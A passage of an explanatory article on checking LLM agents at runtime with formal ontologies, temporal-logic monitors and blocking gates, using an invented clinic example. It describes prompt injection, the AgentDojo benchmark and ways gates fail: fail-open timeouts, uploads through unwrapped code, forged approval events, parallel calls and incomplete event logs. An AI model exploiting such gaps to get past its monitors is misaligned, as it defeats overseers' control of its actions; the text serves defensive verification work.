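# Checking the behaviour of LLM agents at runtime against a fixed formal ontology

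## Agents, traces, ontologies and monitors

Checking an agent at runtime against a formal ontology is a method for controlling software agents built on large language models (LLMs). Engineers first define a vocabulary for the kinds of action an agent can take and write rules in that vocabulary. While the agent works, one program translates each action into the vocabulary and a second program checks the result against the rules. This check uses formal logic and no language model, so it always gives the same answer for the same input. The method draws on knowledge representation, the branch of computer science that developed ontologies, and on runtime verification, a set of techniques for checking a running program against a formal statement of what it should do.

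Agents now read mailboxes, move money, edit shared documents and sometimes operate physical devices. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, point out that the harm in such work often lies in a sequence of steps that each look ordinary. Deleting a file is routine if someone approved it and a serious fault if nobody did, but the command is the same either way. A filter that checks each command in isolation cannot tell the two cases apart.

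### How an agent produces a trace

An LLM agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and receives their results. The typical action is a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with given arguments, such as `send_email` with an address and a text. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) breaks the agent's work into steps. At step i, the model proposes a tool name nᵢ and arguments aᵢ, the environment runs the tool and returns a result rᵢ, and the program adds that result to the text the model uses to choose its next action. Each step leaves a record (nᵢ, aᵢ, rᵢ, i), and the trace is the ordered list of these records. Kekatos and colleagues also include the messages between user and agent in the trace. Neither definition includes the model's internal reasoning.

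The same request can produce different traces. A language model computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, and the surrounding program usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A different choice early in a run can lead to a different tool call, whose result changes the model's later input. Tool results can also differ between runs because a mailbox has received new messages or a search engine returns different pages. The provider may also replace the model between runs. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, describes LLMs as "stochastic, non-deterministic, and continually updated", and argues that their opaque reasoning makes formal verification before deployment impractical.

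The differences may not show in the answer. Elkoussy and Perez illustrate this with an agent that answers questions about program code. Given identical prompts, one run searches the code and opens a file before answering, while another gives the same answer without retrieving anything. Both runs pass a test that checks only the answer, but the second relies on what the model retained from training, so its answer may be wrong once the code changes.

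*An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) reports an experiment on a demonstration system of three cooperating agents, which handled weather questions, greetings and farewells. Each configuration ran the same short script ten times. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a strong model at the time, in all three roles, every run followed the expected order of tool calls. With the much smaller Llama 3.2 in the greeting and farewell roles, seven runs followed it and three did not. In the failed run that the paper prints, the greeting agent greeted the user and then handed control to itself instead of back to the weather agent. Checks written beforehand flagged the failures. Ten runs are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that the same configuration can succeed on one run and fail on another, so one correct run doesn't show that the system is reliable. Reading the agent's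 code doesn't show this either, because the code lets the model choose the action.

### Ontologies and event vocabularies

A formal ontology is a vocabulary with logical axioms. Its classes name kinds of thing, its relations link members of those classes, and its axioms state what holds for all members. The TBox (from "terminological") holds the general axioms, and the ABox (from "assertional") holds the facts about the case at hand. *SecureGARD* (Xiong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies this division to agents. Its TBox records which states of affairs an action requires, establishes, invalidates or can observe. The ontology is "fixed" in the sense that this TBox is frozen before deployment. The ABox belongs to a single task and changes as the agent works.

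Take an invented case. A clinic runs an agent that handles referrals, and the clinic's rule is that the agent may send a patient record only to a verified recipient and only after a physician has approved the release of that record. The ontology has the classes PatientRecord, ApprovedRecord, Recipient, VerifiedRecipient, Disclosure, EmailRecord and FaxRecord, and the relations discloses and sentTo. Its TBox holds five axioms, in which the sign ⊑ means that every member of the class on the left is also a member of the class on the right:

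- ApprovedRecord ⊑ PatientRecord
- VerifiedRecipient ⊑ Recipient
- EmailRecord ⊑ Disclosure
- FaxRecord ⊑ Disclosure
- Disclosure ⊑ ∃discloses.PatientRecord ⊓ ∃sentTo.Recipient (every disclosure discloses some patient record and goes to some recipient)

When a task begins, the ABox contains PatientRecord(r17), PatientRecord(r71) and Recipient(osei), where Osei is a specialist at another hospital. Suppose the agent calls the tool `fax_record` with the arguments r17 and osei. Grounding, the translation of a raw tool call or result into the terms of the ontology, adds an individual a1 with the facts FaxRecord(a1), discloses(a1, r17) and sentTo(a1, osei). A reasoner, a program that draws logical conclusions from an ontology, then uses the fourth axiom to derive Disclosure(a1). The clinic's rule applies to all disclosures, so it covers the fax without mentioning fax machines. It would also cover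 a new messaging tool once someone added an axiom placing the tool's class under Disclosure. Xiong and colleagues use the same inheritance to apply rules to tools that have different names but do the same job.

Ontology languages such as OWL, the Web Ontology Language, adopt the open-world assumption, under which a statement that the ontology neither contains nor implies is unknown, not false. In a company's customer database, by contrast, anyone absent usually counts as not being a customer. In the clinic, the opening ABox lacks VerifiedRecipient(osei), so a reasoner cannot conclude that Osei is verified, but it also cannot conclude from this gap that he is unverified.

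A checker still has to decide whether to release a fax or hold it back. Xiong and colleagues take the set of states that the action requires, remove those that the ABox records as verified, and let the action proceed only if none remain. Otherwise the action waits, and the agent may look for the missing evidence. This amounts to a closed-world test on top of the ontology, since a missing fact stops the action just as a false one would. The label "waiting" keeps some of the open-world distinction, because it allows that the fact may still be found.

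Many systems that check agents use a bare event vocabulary, which is a fixed list of typed events without axioms, instead of an ontology. Kekatos and colleagues sort risky tool calls into five types: destructive actions, the removal of protections, financial commitments, exports of data, and changes to devices or configurations. They use keywords to assign each call to a type. One recording in STAC, a published collection of attacks on agents, contains the calls `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete`. The first two calls produce no event, the third becomes an approval, and the fourth becomes a destructive action. There is no reasoner, so if the keywords miss a tool that faxes records, the system has no other way to recognise the call as an export of data. Much of the evidence on runtime checking of agents comes from vocabularies of this kind, so it is relevant to checking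 typed events over time but hardly at all to what axioms add.

### Monitors and rules about time

An ontology describes what an action is, but the clinic's rule also requires the approval to come before the fax. To check that order, the method borrows from runtime verification. The field took its name from a 2001 workshop and grew out of model checking, in which a tool examines every possible run of a mathematical model of a system. In *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, Leucker and Schallhart (2008) define the task more narrowly, as checking whether one run satisfies or violates a given property. They define a monitor as "a device that reads a finite trace and yields a certain verdict". A monitor can work online, while the system runs, or offline, on a recording. Because it needs only the observed run and no model of the system, they recommend the technique for components whose inner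 workings are unavailable, and an LLM is such a component.

Temporal logic supplies operators for rules about order. Four are enough to follow most work on agents:

- □φ, "always": φ holds at every point of the trace.
- ◆φ, "once in the past": φ holds now or held at some earlier point.
- ◆[0,24h]φ, "once within a time window": φ holds now or held at some point in the last 24 hours.
- ◇φ, "eventually": φ holds now or will hold at some later point.

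Write verified(p) for the event that puts VerifiedRecipient(p) into the ABox, approved(r) for the event that puts ApprovedRecord(r) there, and disclose(r, p) for any disclosure of record r to recipient p. The clinic's rule then reads:

□ ∀r ∀p ( disclose(r, p) → ( ◆verified(p) ∧ ◆approved(r) ) )

The formula requires that whenever the agent discloses any record r to any recipient p, p has been verified and r has been approved. Kekatos and colleagues call this kind of rule, in which a risky type of action needs a matching condition earlier in the trace, an obligation. If the clinic wanted approvals to expire after a day, it would replace ◆approved(r) with ◆[0,24h]approved(r). The monitor would then need the time of each event as well as its place in the sequence.

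A simple monitor can check the clinic's rule. It keeps a set of verified recipients and a set of approved records, both empty at the start. Each verified(p) event adds p to the first set, and each approved(r) event adds r to the second. On disclose(r, p), the monitor reports a violation if either p or r is missing from its set. The two traces below have the same first two steps and differ at the third.

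| Step | Tool call and result | Event | Verified | Approved | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, both traces | `find_contact(osei)`: the clinic's directory lists him | verified(osei) | osei | none | no violation so far |
| 2, both traces | `ask_approval(r17)`: the physician agrees | approved(r17) | osei | r17 | no violation so far |
| 3, compliant trace | `fax_record(r17, osei)` | disclose(r17, osei) | osei | r17 | no violation so far |
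| 3, violating trace | `email_record(r71, osei)` | disclose(r71, osei) | osei | r17 | violation |

At steps 1 and 2 the agent discloses nothing, so the rule holds trivially. At step 3 of the compliant trace, the monitor finds osei among the verified recipients and r17 among the approved records. At step 3 of the violating trace, it finds osei again, but the agent has transposed the digits of r17, and r71 has no approval. A cruder rule requiring only that some approval precede any disclosure would have let the email pass. Kekatos and colleagues accept that weakness in their generic rules, where an approval counts for the whole recorded sequence. They need further rules, with variables for a particular payee or recipient, to link a condition to what it concerns.

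*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) defines a monitor as a set of states Q with a starting state q₀, a set Σ of possible observations, a set V of verdicts, a transition function δ: Q × Σ → Q, and a verdict function λ: Q → V ∪ {⊥}, where ⊥ means no verdict. On observation σ, the monitor moves from state q to q′ = δ(q, σ) and returns λ(q′). In the clinic, a state consists of the contents of the two sets and a record of any violation. Because δ is a function, each state and observation lead to exactly one next state. The starting state and the sequence of observations therefore determine the final state and its verdict, even if the agent itself is unpredictable.

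Chance affects which trace occurs, before the monitor checks it. If the clinic's agent transposes digits in one run out of fifty, the monitor reports one violation, and it reports the same one every time someone replays the fifty recordings. Kekatos and colleagues use replay to study the checking separately from the model's randomness. The argument covers only what happens after the observations reach the monitor. If a language model does the grounding, two passes over the same tool call may produce different events and therefore different verdicts. A reproducible verdict can also be wrong, for instance if the grounding step discards the record number.

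### What a finite trace can show

The clinic's rule is a safety property, a rule that something bad never happens. If the bad thing does happen, a finite trace shows it, and no later event repairs the violation. A liveness property is a rule that something good eventually happens, for instance that the recipient of every record eventually confirms receipt:

□ ∀r ∀p ( disclose(r, p) → ◇confirmed(r, p) )

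No finite trace can show a violation of this rule while the run can still continue, because the confirmation may yet arrive. Elkoussy and Perez face the same problem with a rule that every search must eventually lead to a citation. Their system evaluates such rules only after the run has ended, when no further event can occur. Another solution is to add a deadline. "The recipient confirms within 24 hours" is a safety property, since 24 hours without a confirmation are finite evidence of a violation.

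For the same reason, Leucker and Schallhart argue for three verdicts (true, false and inconclusive) instead of two. On the clinic's rule, a monitor reading an unfinished run can return "false" or "inconclusive" but never "true", because the next call might be a violation. The table entry "no violation so far" means "inconclusive". More generally, a monitor can return only negative verdicts on safety properties, but it can return positive verdicts on certain liveness properties, such as the rule that the agent asks for approval at least once (Della Monica and Francalanza, 2019).

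### From monitor to gate

Runtime verification in its original sense only detects violations. The monitor in the clinic would report the email with record r71, but the email would still go out. A gate is a monitor that holds an action until it reaches a verdict, and it can block the action. Ferrando marks this difference with two kinds of event. An observation event reports an activity without delaying it. The system issues a decision event before an operation and holds the operation until the monitors answer. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such checks, distinguishes guardrails that decide whether a proposed tool call should proceed from monitors that follow the execution, and from inspections of traces and side effects afterwards.

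Elkoussy and Perez use one set of rules both to score finished traces and to gate calls. For gating, their system appends the proposed call to the trace so far, checks the extended trace, and runs the call only if it definitely violates none of the rules that the system can enforce during a run. In one of their settings, the agent can override a block by repeating the call. In the clinic, a strict gate would check the third step of the violating trace while it was still a proposal and block the email, because the trace contains no approval for r71.

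A monitor that blocks requests, unlike a passive one, needs a rule for handling blocked attempts. Suppose the agent's request is blocked, and it then obtains approval for r71 and tries again. If the monitor has recorded the first attempt as a disclosure, it stays in its violation state permanently, and a gate that blocks in that state will refuse the corrected request too. Ferrando therefore separates attempts from completed effects. A recoverable gate checks whether the present request is permissible given what has actually happened, and the refused attempt stays in the log for auditors. Clearing the monitor's memory after each refusal does not work in general, because it would also erase the verification of Osei and the approval of r17.

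Gates matter most when someone is trying to misdirect the agent. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, hoping the model will follow them. The attacker might send the clinic a message claiming that an outside address is already verified and asking for record r17. In the example, only a match in the clinic's directory produces the event verified(p), so the claim does not add the address to the set of verified recipients, and a gate stops the disclosure even if the model treats the claim as true.

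*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for such attacks. Its first version contains 97 user tasks in simulated office, messaging, travel and banking environments, and 629 security test cases that each pair a user task with an attacker's goal. After each run, ordinary program code inspects the state of the environment and checks separately whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker achieved the goal. The benchmark does not use a language model as judge because an injection that deceives the agent might also deceive the judge.

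## What a checker can see, express and prevent

A monitor can check only the events that grounding passes to it. In the clinic, the call `fax_record(r17, osei)` reaches the monitor as disclose(r17, osei), without the name of the tool, the text of the cover sheet or the contents of the record. Omitting these details does no harm because the clinic's rule doesn't depend on them. If grounding also omitted the record number, no monitor could check the rule. Ferrando gives a condition that separates harmless omissions from harmful ones.

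### What grounding has to preserve

Let τ be a trace up to some point, and let H be the set of all such traces that can occur in a deployment. Write obs(τ) for the sequence of events that the monitor receives after grounding has translated τ and discarded whatever it treats as irrelevant. Write b(τ) for the correct answer to the rule on τ, for instance "violated" or "not violated so far". The observation is sufficient for the rule if

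for all τ and τ′ in H: obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′).

The observation is sufficient if the rule gives the same answer for any two traces in H that look the same after grounding. An exact monitor is a function f that receives only obs(τ) and returns b(τ) for every trace τ in H. Such a function exists if and only if the observation is sufficient.

To prove this, first suppose f exists and obs(τ) = obs(τ′). Then b(τ) = f(obs(τ)) = f(obs(τ′)) = b(τ′), so the condition holds. Conversely, suppose the condition holds. For each possible observation w, pick any trace τ with obs(τ) = w and define f(w) as b(τ). The choice of τ doesn't matter, because all traces with observation w have the same correct answer, so f is exact.

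The running example fails the condition once grounding drops the record number:

| Trace | What the monitor receives | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| verified(osei), approved(r17), disclose(r17, osei) | verified(osei), approved, disclose(osei) | not violated so far |
| verified(osei), approved(r17), disclose(r71, osei) | verified(osei), approved, disclose(osei) | violated |

Any function returns the same output for the same input, so every monitor is wrong about one of these traces. More memory or a better algorithm cannot help, because the information that distinguishes the traces is lost before it reaches the monitor.

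The same reduced events are sufficient for the cruder rule that some approval must precede any disclosure, because both traces get the same verdict under that rule. Sufficiency depends on the rule as well as the observation, so engineers have to check it again for each new rule. Grounding can also hide data safely, for example by replacing every record number with a code, provided that different records always receive different codes. Ferrando's example is a trusted yes-or-no value for approval. The monitor doesn't need the credential behind it if a trusted program has validated the credential and tied the approval to the right case.

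The set H has to include the traces that the agent's mistakes produce. Dropping the number would be harmless if every task at the clinic involved exactly one record, but an agent that transposes digits can bring a second record into a task meant for one.

Ferrando tested what happens when identifiers are dropped in a workflow that combines LangGraph, a framework for building agents, with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which agents call external tools. The rule required an approval for an incident before a report on that same incident. Scripted actions, rather than a language model, produced eight reporting requests, six unsafe and two safe. With incident identifiers in place, the system blocked all six unsafe requests and released both safe ones. When Ferrando erased the identifiers from the temporal monitor's input, the system allowed a report on incident B after an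 approval for incident A. The sequences were built to expose this error, so they show that it can happen but not how often it would.

When a gate observes too little to judge some requests, it can refuse every ambiguous one, but it then blocks harmless requests too. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, describes this trade-off with two rates. The miss rate is the share of violating proposals that the gate releases, and the false-block rate is the share of compliant proposals that it stops. The available information and the limit on the miss rate determine the lowest achievable false-block rate, and no combination of classifiers that use the same information can go below it. More detailed information can lower this minimum but never raises it.

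In the extreme case of the clinic without record numbers, the gate receives identical input for correct and transposed disclosures, so it must block both with the same probability p. Its false-block rate is p and its miss rate is 1 − p. It would have to block 90 per cent of the correct disclosures to block 90 per cent of the transposed ones.

### Rules that count events

Filtering can change the meaning of a rule even when every discarded event looks irrelevant. Suppose the clinic requires the approval to lie at most three events before the disclosure, and the agent produces this trace:

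approved(r17), read, read, read, disclose(r17, osei)

The disclosure violates the rule because the approval came four events earlier. If grounding discards the three read events in between, the approval appears to have come just one event earlier, and the monitor reports no violation. A trace with only one read event would comply with the rule but look the same after filtering, so the filtered trace doesn't contain enough information to check this rule.

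Ferrando's incident-response example has rules of this form. A repair requires an approval within the last six steps and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the system's state) within the last three. The monitor's clock advances one step when the gate holds a tool call for a decision and another when the tool finishes successfully, so six steps correspond to about three completed calls. This is easy to overlook when choosing the limit.

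The opposite error makes approvals look too old. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, study agents that support military staff, for instance in evacuating casualties. One call in their system can make several facts true at once, such as when it gives a record a new location and opens a communication channel. If grounding passed these facts on one by one, a monitor that advances with each event would count several steps where the agent took one. They therefore put all facts from one call at a single point in the trace. They warn that a mistake here makes time windows the wrong length without producing an error message.

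Rules that measure time by the clock avoid the problem as long as grounding keeps the timestamps. The formula ◆[0,24h]approved(r) depends on when the approval took place, regardless of how many events occur between the approval and the disclosure.

### When a gate prevents violations

An exact monitor can still fail to prevent anything, for example if its verdict comes after the fax has gone out. Ferrando proves that a gate prevents violations under four assumptions. Let u be the sequence of effects completed so far, x the effect that the agent now proposes, and ux the sequence u followed by x. Let L be the set of sequences that the rule permits. L contains the empty sequence, and whenever it contains a sequence, it also contains every earlier part of that sequence, as one would expect of a safety property. The assumptions are:

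1. Every effect passes through a point at which a gate can hold it.
2. The system handles decisions and effects one at a time, so the gate checks x against the true history u.
3. For every x with ux outside L, a mandatory gate rejects x before its release.
4. If the gate rejects x or fails to answer, x does not take effect.

Under these assumptions, every sequence of completed effects lies in L. The proof is by induction. The completed sequence starts empty, and the empty sequence lies in L. Suppose the completed sequence u lies in L and the agent proposes x. If the gate blocks x, the completed sequence is still u. If the system releases x, then the gate did not reject it (assumption 4). Since the gate rejects any x that would lead outside L (assumption 3), ux lies in L.

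The proof makes no assumption about how the agent chooses x, so it covers both a careless agent and one controlled by a prompt injection. The only remaining doubt is whether the four assumptions hold.

Assumption 1 fails if the clinic's agent can also run code with network access. The code can upload a record without calling `fax_record` or `email_record`, so no gate holds the upload. Ferrando's software controls only the operations that engineers have wrapped, so it does not control what happens inside a remote agent to which the first agent delegates work.

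The second assumption matters when the agent makes calls in parallel. Suppose each approval covers only one disclosure, and the agent proposes to fax and email r17 at the same moment. The gate checks both calls against the same history, finds an unused approval each time and releases both. To prevent this, the system has to treat each check and the release that follows it as one indivisible step. Recording events in a fixed order isn't enough. The clinic's original rule still works with parallel calls because its approvals are never used up or withdrawn.

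Most grounding errors violate assumption 3. If grounding fails to classify a new messaging tool as a disclosure, the gate has no basis for rejecting the call. The assumption also fails if the observation is insufficient, or if the system queries the monitor without waiting for the result.

Assumption 4 concerns failures of the monitor. Some systems "fail open", releasing an action when the monitor times out. This keeps the agent working during an outage, but it also lets anyone who can slow the monitor down get an action through unchecked. A system that fails closed blocks the action instead, so the theorem still applies.

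The theorem also assumes that the recorded history is accurate. If an attacker can create a false approved(r71) event, the disclosure of r71 is permitted and the proof still holds. Both kinds of gap appear in the simulated missions of Kekatos and colleagues, where three tools placed records without triggering the rule on permitted locations, and a forged authorisation satisfied another rule.

### Attempts and effects

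The induction depends on u staying unchanged when x is blocked, which holds because u contains only completed effects. If u also included rejected attempts, the first one would change it to ux. Neither ux nor any continuation of it is in L, so the gate would refuse even the corrected request for r71.

Ferrando calls this fail-stop behaviour. It suits a task that the operator wants to abandon after the first violation.

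A checker has to count different events at different moments. In Ferrando's implementation, an approval counts only when the approving tool has finished successfully, while a repair or an external report counts as soon as the agent proposes it. Otherwise, the agent could satisfy the rule just by requesting approval, and the checker would judge a disclosure only after the record had left the clinic.

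Some rules depend on the state that an action would bring about, such as where a record could travel after a new channel opens. To check these rules, Kekatos and colleagues apply the proposed call to a copy of their model of the world, check the resulting state and discard the copy. They update the original model only if the call is permitted.

A blocked call can still influence the agent, which may read the refusal and try another approach. Ray's model removes blocked actions from the history before judging it, and leaves out their side effects, such as delays and retries. The safety guarantee still holds because it covers every possible stream of proposals. Estimates of usefulness are less robust. Ray shows that recordings made without a gate do not in general determine the trade-off between violations and false blocks in a gated system, because a refused agent may do things that no recording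 contains.

### Rules that no gate can enforce

Computer security researchers studied runtime enforcement long before LLM agents existed. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider considered all mechanisms that watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to violate a policy. He excluded mechanisms that analyse the program's code to learn about its other possible runs. He argued in three steps that the remaining mechanisms can enforce only safety properties.

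A mechanism of this kind has access only to the current run, so it can enforce only policies that can be checked on each run separately. This excludes some familiar policies. Suppose the clinic requires that nobody can infer a patient's diagnosis from the agent's emails. Whether an email reveals the diagnosis depends on what the agent would have written had the diagnosis been different, and a single run doesn't contain that information. The clinic could instead enforce a stricter rule, such as that the agent sends no email after reading a diagnosis, but this would also block harmless messages.

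The mechanism also cannot rely on what a program might do later, because the program may stop at any moment. If a partial run would be unacceptable as a complete run, the mechanism must reject it, even if some continuation would have repaired it. Finally, the mechanism must reject a violating run after finitely many steps. The policies that meet all three conditions are exactly the safety properties, which are policies whose violations always show in a finite part of one run.

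Schneider uses a sale to illustrate the limit of what a monitor can enforce. Once a customer has paid, a monitor can forbid the seller to do anything except deliver, but it cannot guarantee delivery because the seller can stop acting.

Ray adapts the result to agents whose actions cannot be undone. A useful gate has to be transparent as well as safe: if the whole stream of proposals complies with the rule, the gate must release each action unchanged. This requirement rules out the gate that blocks everything. Ray proves that a gate can meet both demands if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate can recognise, with the memory and tests available to it, which finite traces have not yet violated the rule. (Ray sets aside rules that no trace satisfies.)

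If the rule is a safety property and the gate can recognise the acceptable finite traces, the gate enforces the rule by refusing exactly those actions that would lead outside them. If the rule is not a safety property, some infinite trace violates it even though every finite prefix of that trace could still continue into a compliant one. At each step the gate cannot determine whether the trace will violate the rule, so transparency forces it to release the next action. It therefore releases the entire violating trace.

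This covers the clinic's wish that the recipient of every record eventually confirm receipt. Ray's example is the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. An edit automaton, a more powerful monitor, could enforce that rule by holding the payment until the agent proposes the confirmation and then releasing both. Holding the fax would not help the clinic, because Osei can't confirm a fax he hasn't received.

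Ray's condition also requires memory. To enforce a daily limit on transfers, a gate must keep a counter for each recipient and day, and block any transfer that would push the counter above the limit. Ray's theorem also lets rules use judgements such as "this text contains personal data", but it assumes that these judgements are correct. If a fallible classifier makes them, there is again a trade-off between misses and false blocks.

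A 24-hour deadline makes the confirmation rule a safety property, but the gate still can't prevent a violation because it can't stop time from passing. Schneider noticed the same problem with a policy that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. If the limit is a number of program steps instead, a monitor can prevent the violation by halting the program.

In 2012 Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, made this precise by dividing events into those that a mechanism can prevent and those that it can only observe. One of their policies requires a delivery within three time units of each request. No mechanism can enforce this policy. After a request and three clock ticks without a delivery, the policy still holds, so the mechanism must accept the trace. The fourth tick then violates the policy, and the mechanism can only observe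 it. Their other example forbids logins for three time units after a failure. This policy is enforceable because each violation occurs at a login, which the mechanism can prevent.

For a rule to be enforceable, every violation must become unavoidable at an event that the mechanism can prevent. The clinic's time limits must therefore apply to disclosures, which a gate can refuse. It can enforce a 24-hour expiry on approvals by refusing any fax that relies on an older one. The gate can also refuse new disclosures to anyone who has left an earlier one unconfirmed for more than a day. This gives recipients a reason to confirm but can't force them to.

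Liveness rules are easier to handle when the agent writes its plan in advance. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) uses such a plan to check that the agent will eventually close every ticket it opens. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) judges a running agent's outstanding obligations when the run ends, as Elkoussy and Perez do. By then the check can report a failure but not prevent it.

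### Reachability in a changing network

Some safety rules are enforceable in principle but hard to write down. Suppose the clinic's agent can open links between servers, and the clinic wants to keep patient records away from outside partners. The rule must forbid any path of open links from a server that holds a patient record to a server outside the data-sharing agreement. Checking each server's label isn't enough, because a record on a permitted server may be able to travel through several links to a forbidden one.

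Write E(x, y) if there is an open link from x to y. First-order logic, which has "for all" and "there exists" but no means of repeating a step indefinitely, can express paths up to a given length:

- reach₁(x, y): x = y ∨ E(x, y)
- reach₂(x, y): ∃z ( reach₁(x, z) ∧ reach₁(z, y) )
- reach₄(x, y): ∃z ( reach₂(x, z) ∧ reach₂(z, y) )

Each line is a formula that covers paths up to twice as long as the line before it, but still only up to a fixed length. A standard result about first-order logic is that no single formula expresses reachability correctly for finite networks of every size.

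Kekatos and colleagues extend this to metric first-order temporal logic, which adds operators such as ◆[0,24h] to first-order logic. They consider a rule that keeps casualty records away from servers that may not receive them, and argue that no single formula of this logic detects violations of the rule on networks of every size. They note in a proof sketch that the temporal operators range over moments of the trace and do not follow links within a network. In a trace with a single moment, "φ held at some point up to now" just means "φ holds now", so a formula with past operators reduces to an ordinary first-order formula about one network, which cannot express reachability.

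The paper acknowledges that the theorem's practical consequences are smaller than they first appear. For a known network, an engineer can list all paths, but the list becomes outdated when the agent opens a link, and an attack may depend on that link. The reach formulas avoid this problem because they refer to the links currently open. In a network of 40 servers, the shortest path between any two has at most 39 links, so reach₆₄ is exact no matter which links open or close. It stays exact for networks of up to 65 servers. The paper therefore treats the question as one of engineering effort when the network has a known maximum size. It makes no claim about temporal logics with recursive operators, some of which can express reachability directly.

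A checker can also compute reachability outside the temporal formula. Kekatos and colleagues run a shortest-path algorithm on the current network and combine its result with the verdicts of other monitors. An ontology can also be used to compute reachability, because OWL lets engineers declare a relation transitive. A reasoner then derives linked(a, c) from linked(a, b) and linked(b, c), and does the same for longer chains. When someone closes a link, the system has to withdraw the facts that were derived from it. In both approaches the temporal rule needs only the result, so the checker as a whole can still enforce the rule, even though the theorem limits one rule language.

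### An ontology predicate in temporal logic

A temporal formula and an ontology can work together in one rule. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose to add a predicate onto(d, c) to linear temporal logic, a widely used logic with operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". The letter d names a domain, such as banking, and c names a class in that domain's ontology. The definition reads:

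s ⊨ onto(d, c) if and only if some entity e in extract(s) belongs to instances(d, c).

Here `s` is the agent's current state, including its latest action and what it observed. `extract` finds the entities mentioned in that state, either by reading structured output or by recognising names in text. `instances` returns every member of class `c` in the ontology for domain `d`. In the clinic, `onto(privacy, Disclosure)` would be true of a state in which the agent sends a fax, because the ontology places every `FaxRecord` under `Disclosure`.

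The predicate returns only true or false, not the entity it found, so formulas that use it can't express the clinic's rule. A formula can require an approved record to appear in the trace before any disclosure, but it can't require that record to be the one disclosed. The email with r71 would pass because r17 has approval. An engineer could add a class and a formula for each record, but the ontology would then have to change with every new patient. The clinic's rule avoids this by using variables, ∀r ∀p, which the proposed language lacks.

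The verdict also depends on extract. If extract misses a disclosure in a free-text message, a rule that begins "if there is a disclosure" does not apply and the message goes out. If it misses an approval, the gate blocks a legitimate disclosure. The logic after extraction is exact, but recognising names in text is usually a statistical task with its own error rate.

Tuan and Sanyal illustrate their language with a banking rule that requires the agent to eventually file a report on any transaction over 10,000 dollars. The word "eventually" makes this a liveness property, although they call it a safety property. Their proposed monitor can return "inconclusive" on such a rule, and a gate could not enforce it without a deadline on some action that the gate controls. The paper's experiments concern tests generated from an ontology and do not evaluate the predicate.

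Each evaluation of onto(d, c) requires instance checking, in which a reasoner decides whether an individual belongs to a class. How long this takes depends on the version of OWL. Tuan and Sanyal state that instance checking takes polynomial time in OWL 2 EL and OWL 2 QL, two restricted versions. For OWL 2 DL, a much more expressive version, they give EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in time that grows at most exponentially with the size of the input. They offer no proof or reference for the EXPTIME claim, and it is probably too low, because researchers in description logics, the family of logics behind OWL, usually place OWL 2 DL in a higher class, nondeterministic double exponential time.

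These classes describe the worst case, and a reasoner may answer quickly on a small ontology in any version of the language. The worst case still matters for a gate, because the agent waits while the reasoner works. If the reasoner takes too long, the check times out and the system must either block a possibly harmless action or release an unchecked one. The clinic's five axioms fit within OWL 2 EL because they use only class inclusion, "and" and "there exists". OWL 2 EL would not allow an axiom with "or", or one stating that a disclosure goes *only* to verified recipients. Tuan and Sanyal say that their platform keeps to a restricted vocabulary to make checking efficient.

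### Missing approvals and the open world

The open-world assumption causes trouble as soon as a rule depends on something that has not happened. Suppose the clinic defines a class UnapprovedDisclosure for disclosures of records that are not approved:

Disclosure ⊓ ∃discloses.¬ApprovedRecord ⊑ UnapprovedDisclosure

The gate blocks any action that the reasoner places in this class. The agent proposes to email r71, which nobody has approved. The reasoner cannot conclude that r71 is unapproved just because the ABox contains no approval for it. The class stays empty, and the gate releases the email.

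Another formulation looks stricter and does more damage. The engineer might write the rule directly into the TBox as "disclosures disclose only approved records":

Disclosure ⊑ ∀discloses.ApprovedRecord

A reasoner treats this axiom as a fact about the world and draws conclusions from it. When grounding adds the proposed email to the ABox, the reasoner infers that r71 must be an approved record because the agent is disclosing it. If the gate then checks whether r71 is approved, the check passes, even though the only basis for the approval is the attempted disclosure.

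The remedy is to keep the rule out of the TBox and the attempted email out of the evidence. The gate checks whether ApprovedRecord(r71) follows from the TBox and the confirmed facts, and blocks the email unless it does. Xiong and colleagues apply this closed-world test.

Treating a missing fact as false is justified only if the record of events is complete. Li and colleagues state this assumption explicitly for VIGIL, a system that checks tool calls against rules drawn from written specifications. VIGIL treats the trace as a closed world, so if the trace contains no validation of a file, it treats the file as never validated. This is reliable only if the program that collects events records every tool call, and Li and colleagues note that this program misses computation inside opaque scripts.

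A monitor that receives an incomplete record can block legitimate actions, as happened in one configuration of Ferrando's workflow with LangGraph and MCP. The temporal monitor received only the MCP events, while the approvals took place in LangGraph. It therefore found no approvals and blocked both legitimate reports along with all six unsafe ones. A test that counted only prevented violations would have given this faulty setup a perfect score.

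A missing disclosure has the opposite effect, because if a script uploads a record and the collector doesn't register it, the monitor reports no violation. Treating unknown facts as false is therefore cautious when the fact is a permission, such as an approval, but can hide a violation when the fact is a harmful event, such as a disclosure. Kekatos and colleagues, for example, treat a statement about a record's location as false if the record has no location yet, so such a record never counts as being in a forbidden place. This is sensible for a record that doesn't exist, but a record whose location the system failed to register would also pass.

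## Controlled experiments with an ontology frozen before use

SecureGARD's closed-world test makes an action wait until the system has verified every state the action requires. Xiong and colleagues tested the complete system against prompt injections on three benchmarks, using an ontology they had frozen beforehand, and no attack succeeded. Several components besides the closed-world test contributed to this result.

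### From tool call to decision

The agent's model proposes a call c = (u, θ), where u is the tool and θ holds its arguments. Grounding turns the call into

x = ⟨a, E, R, C⟩

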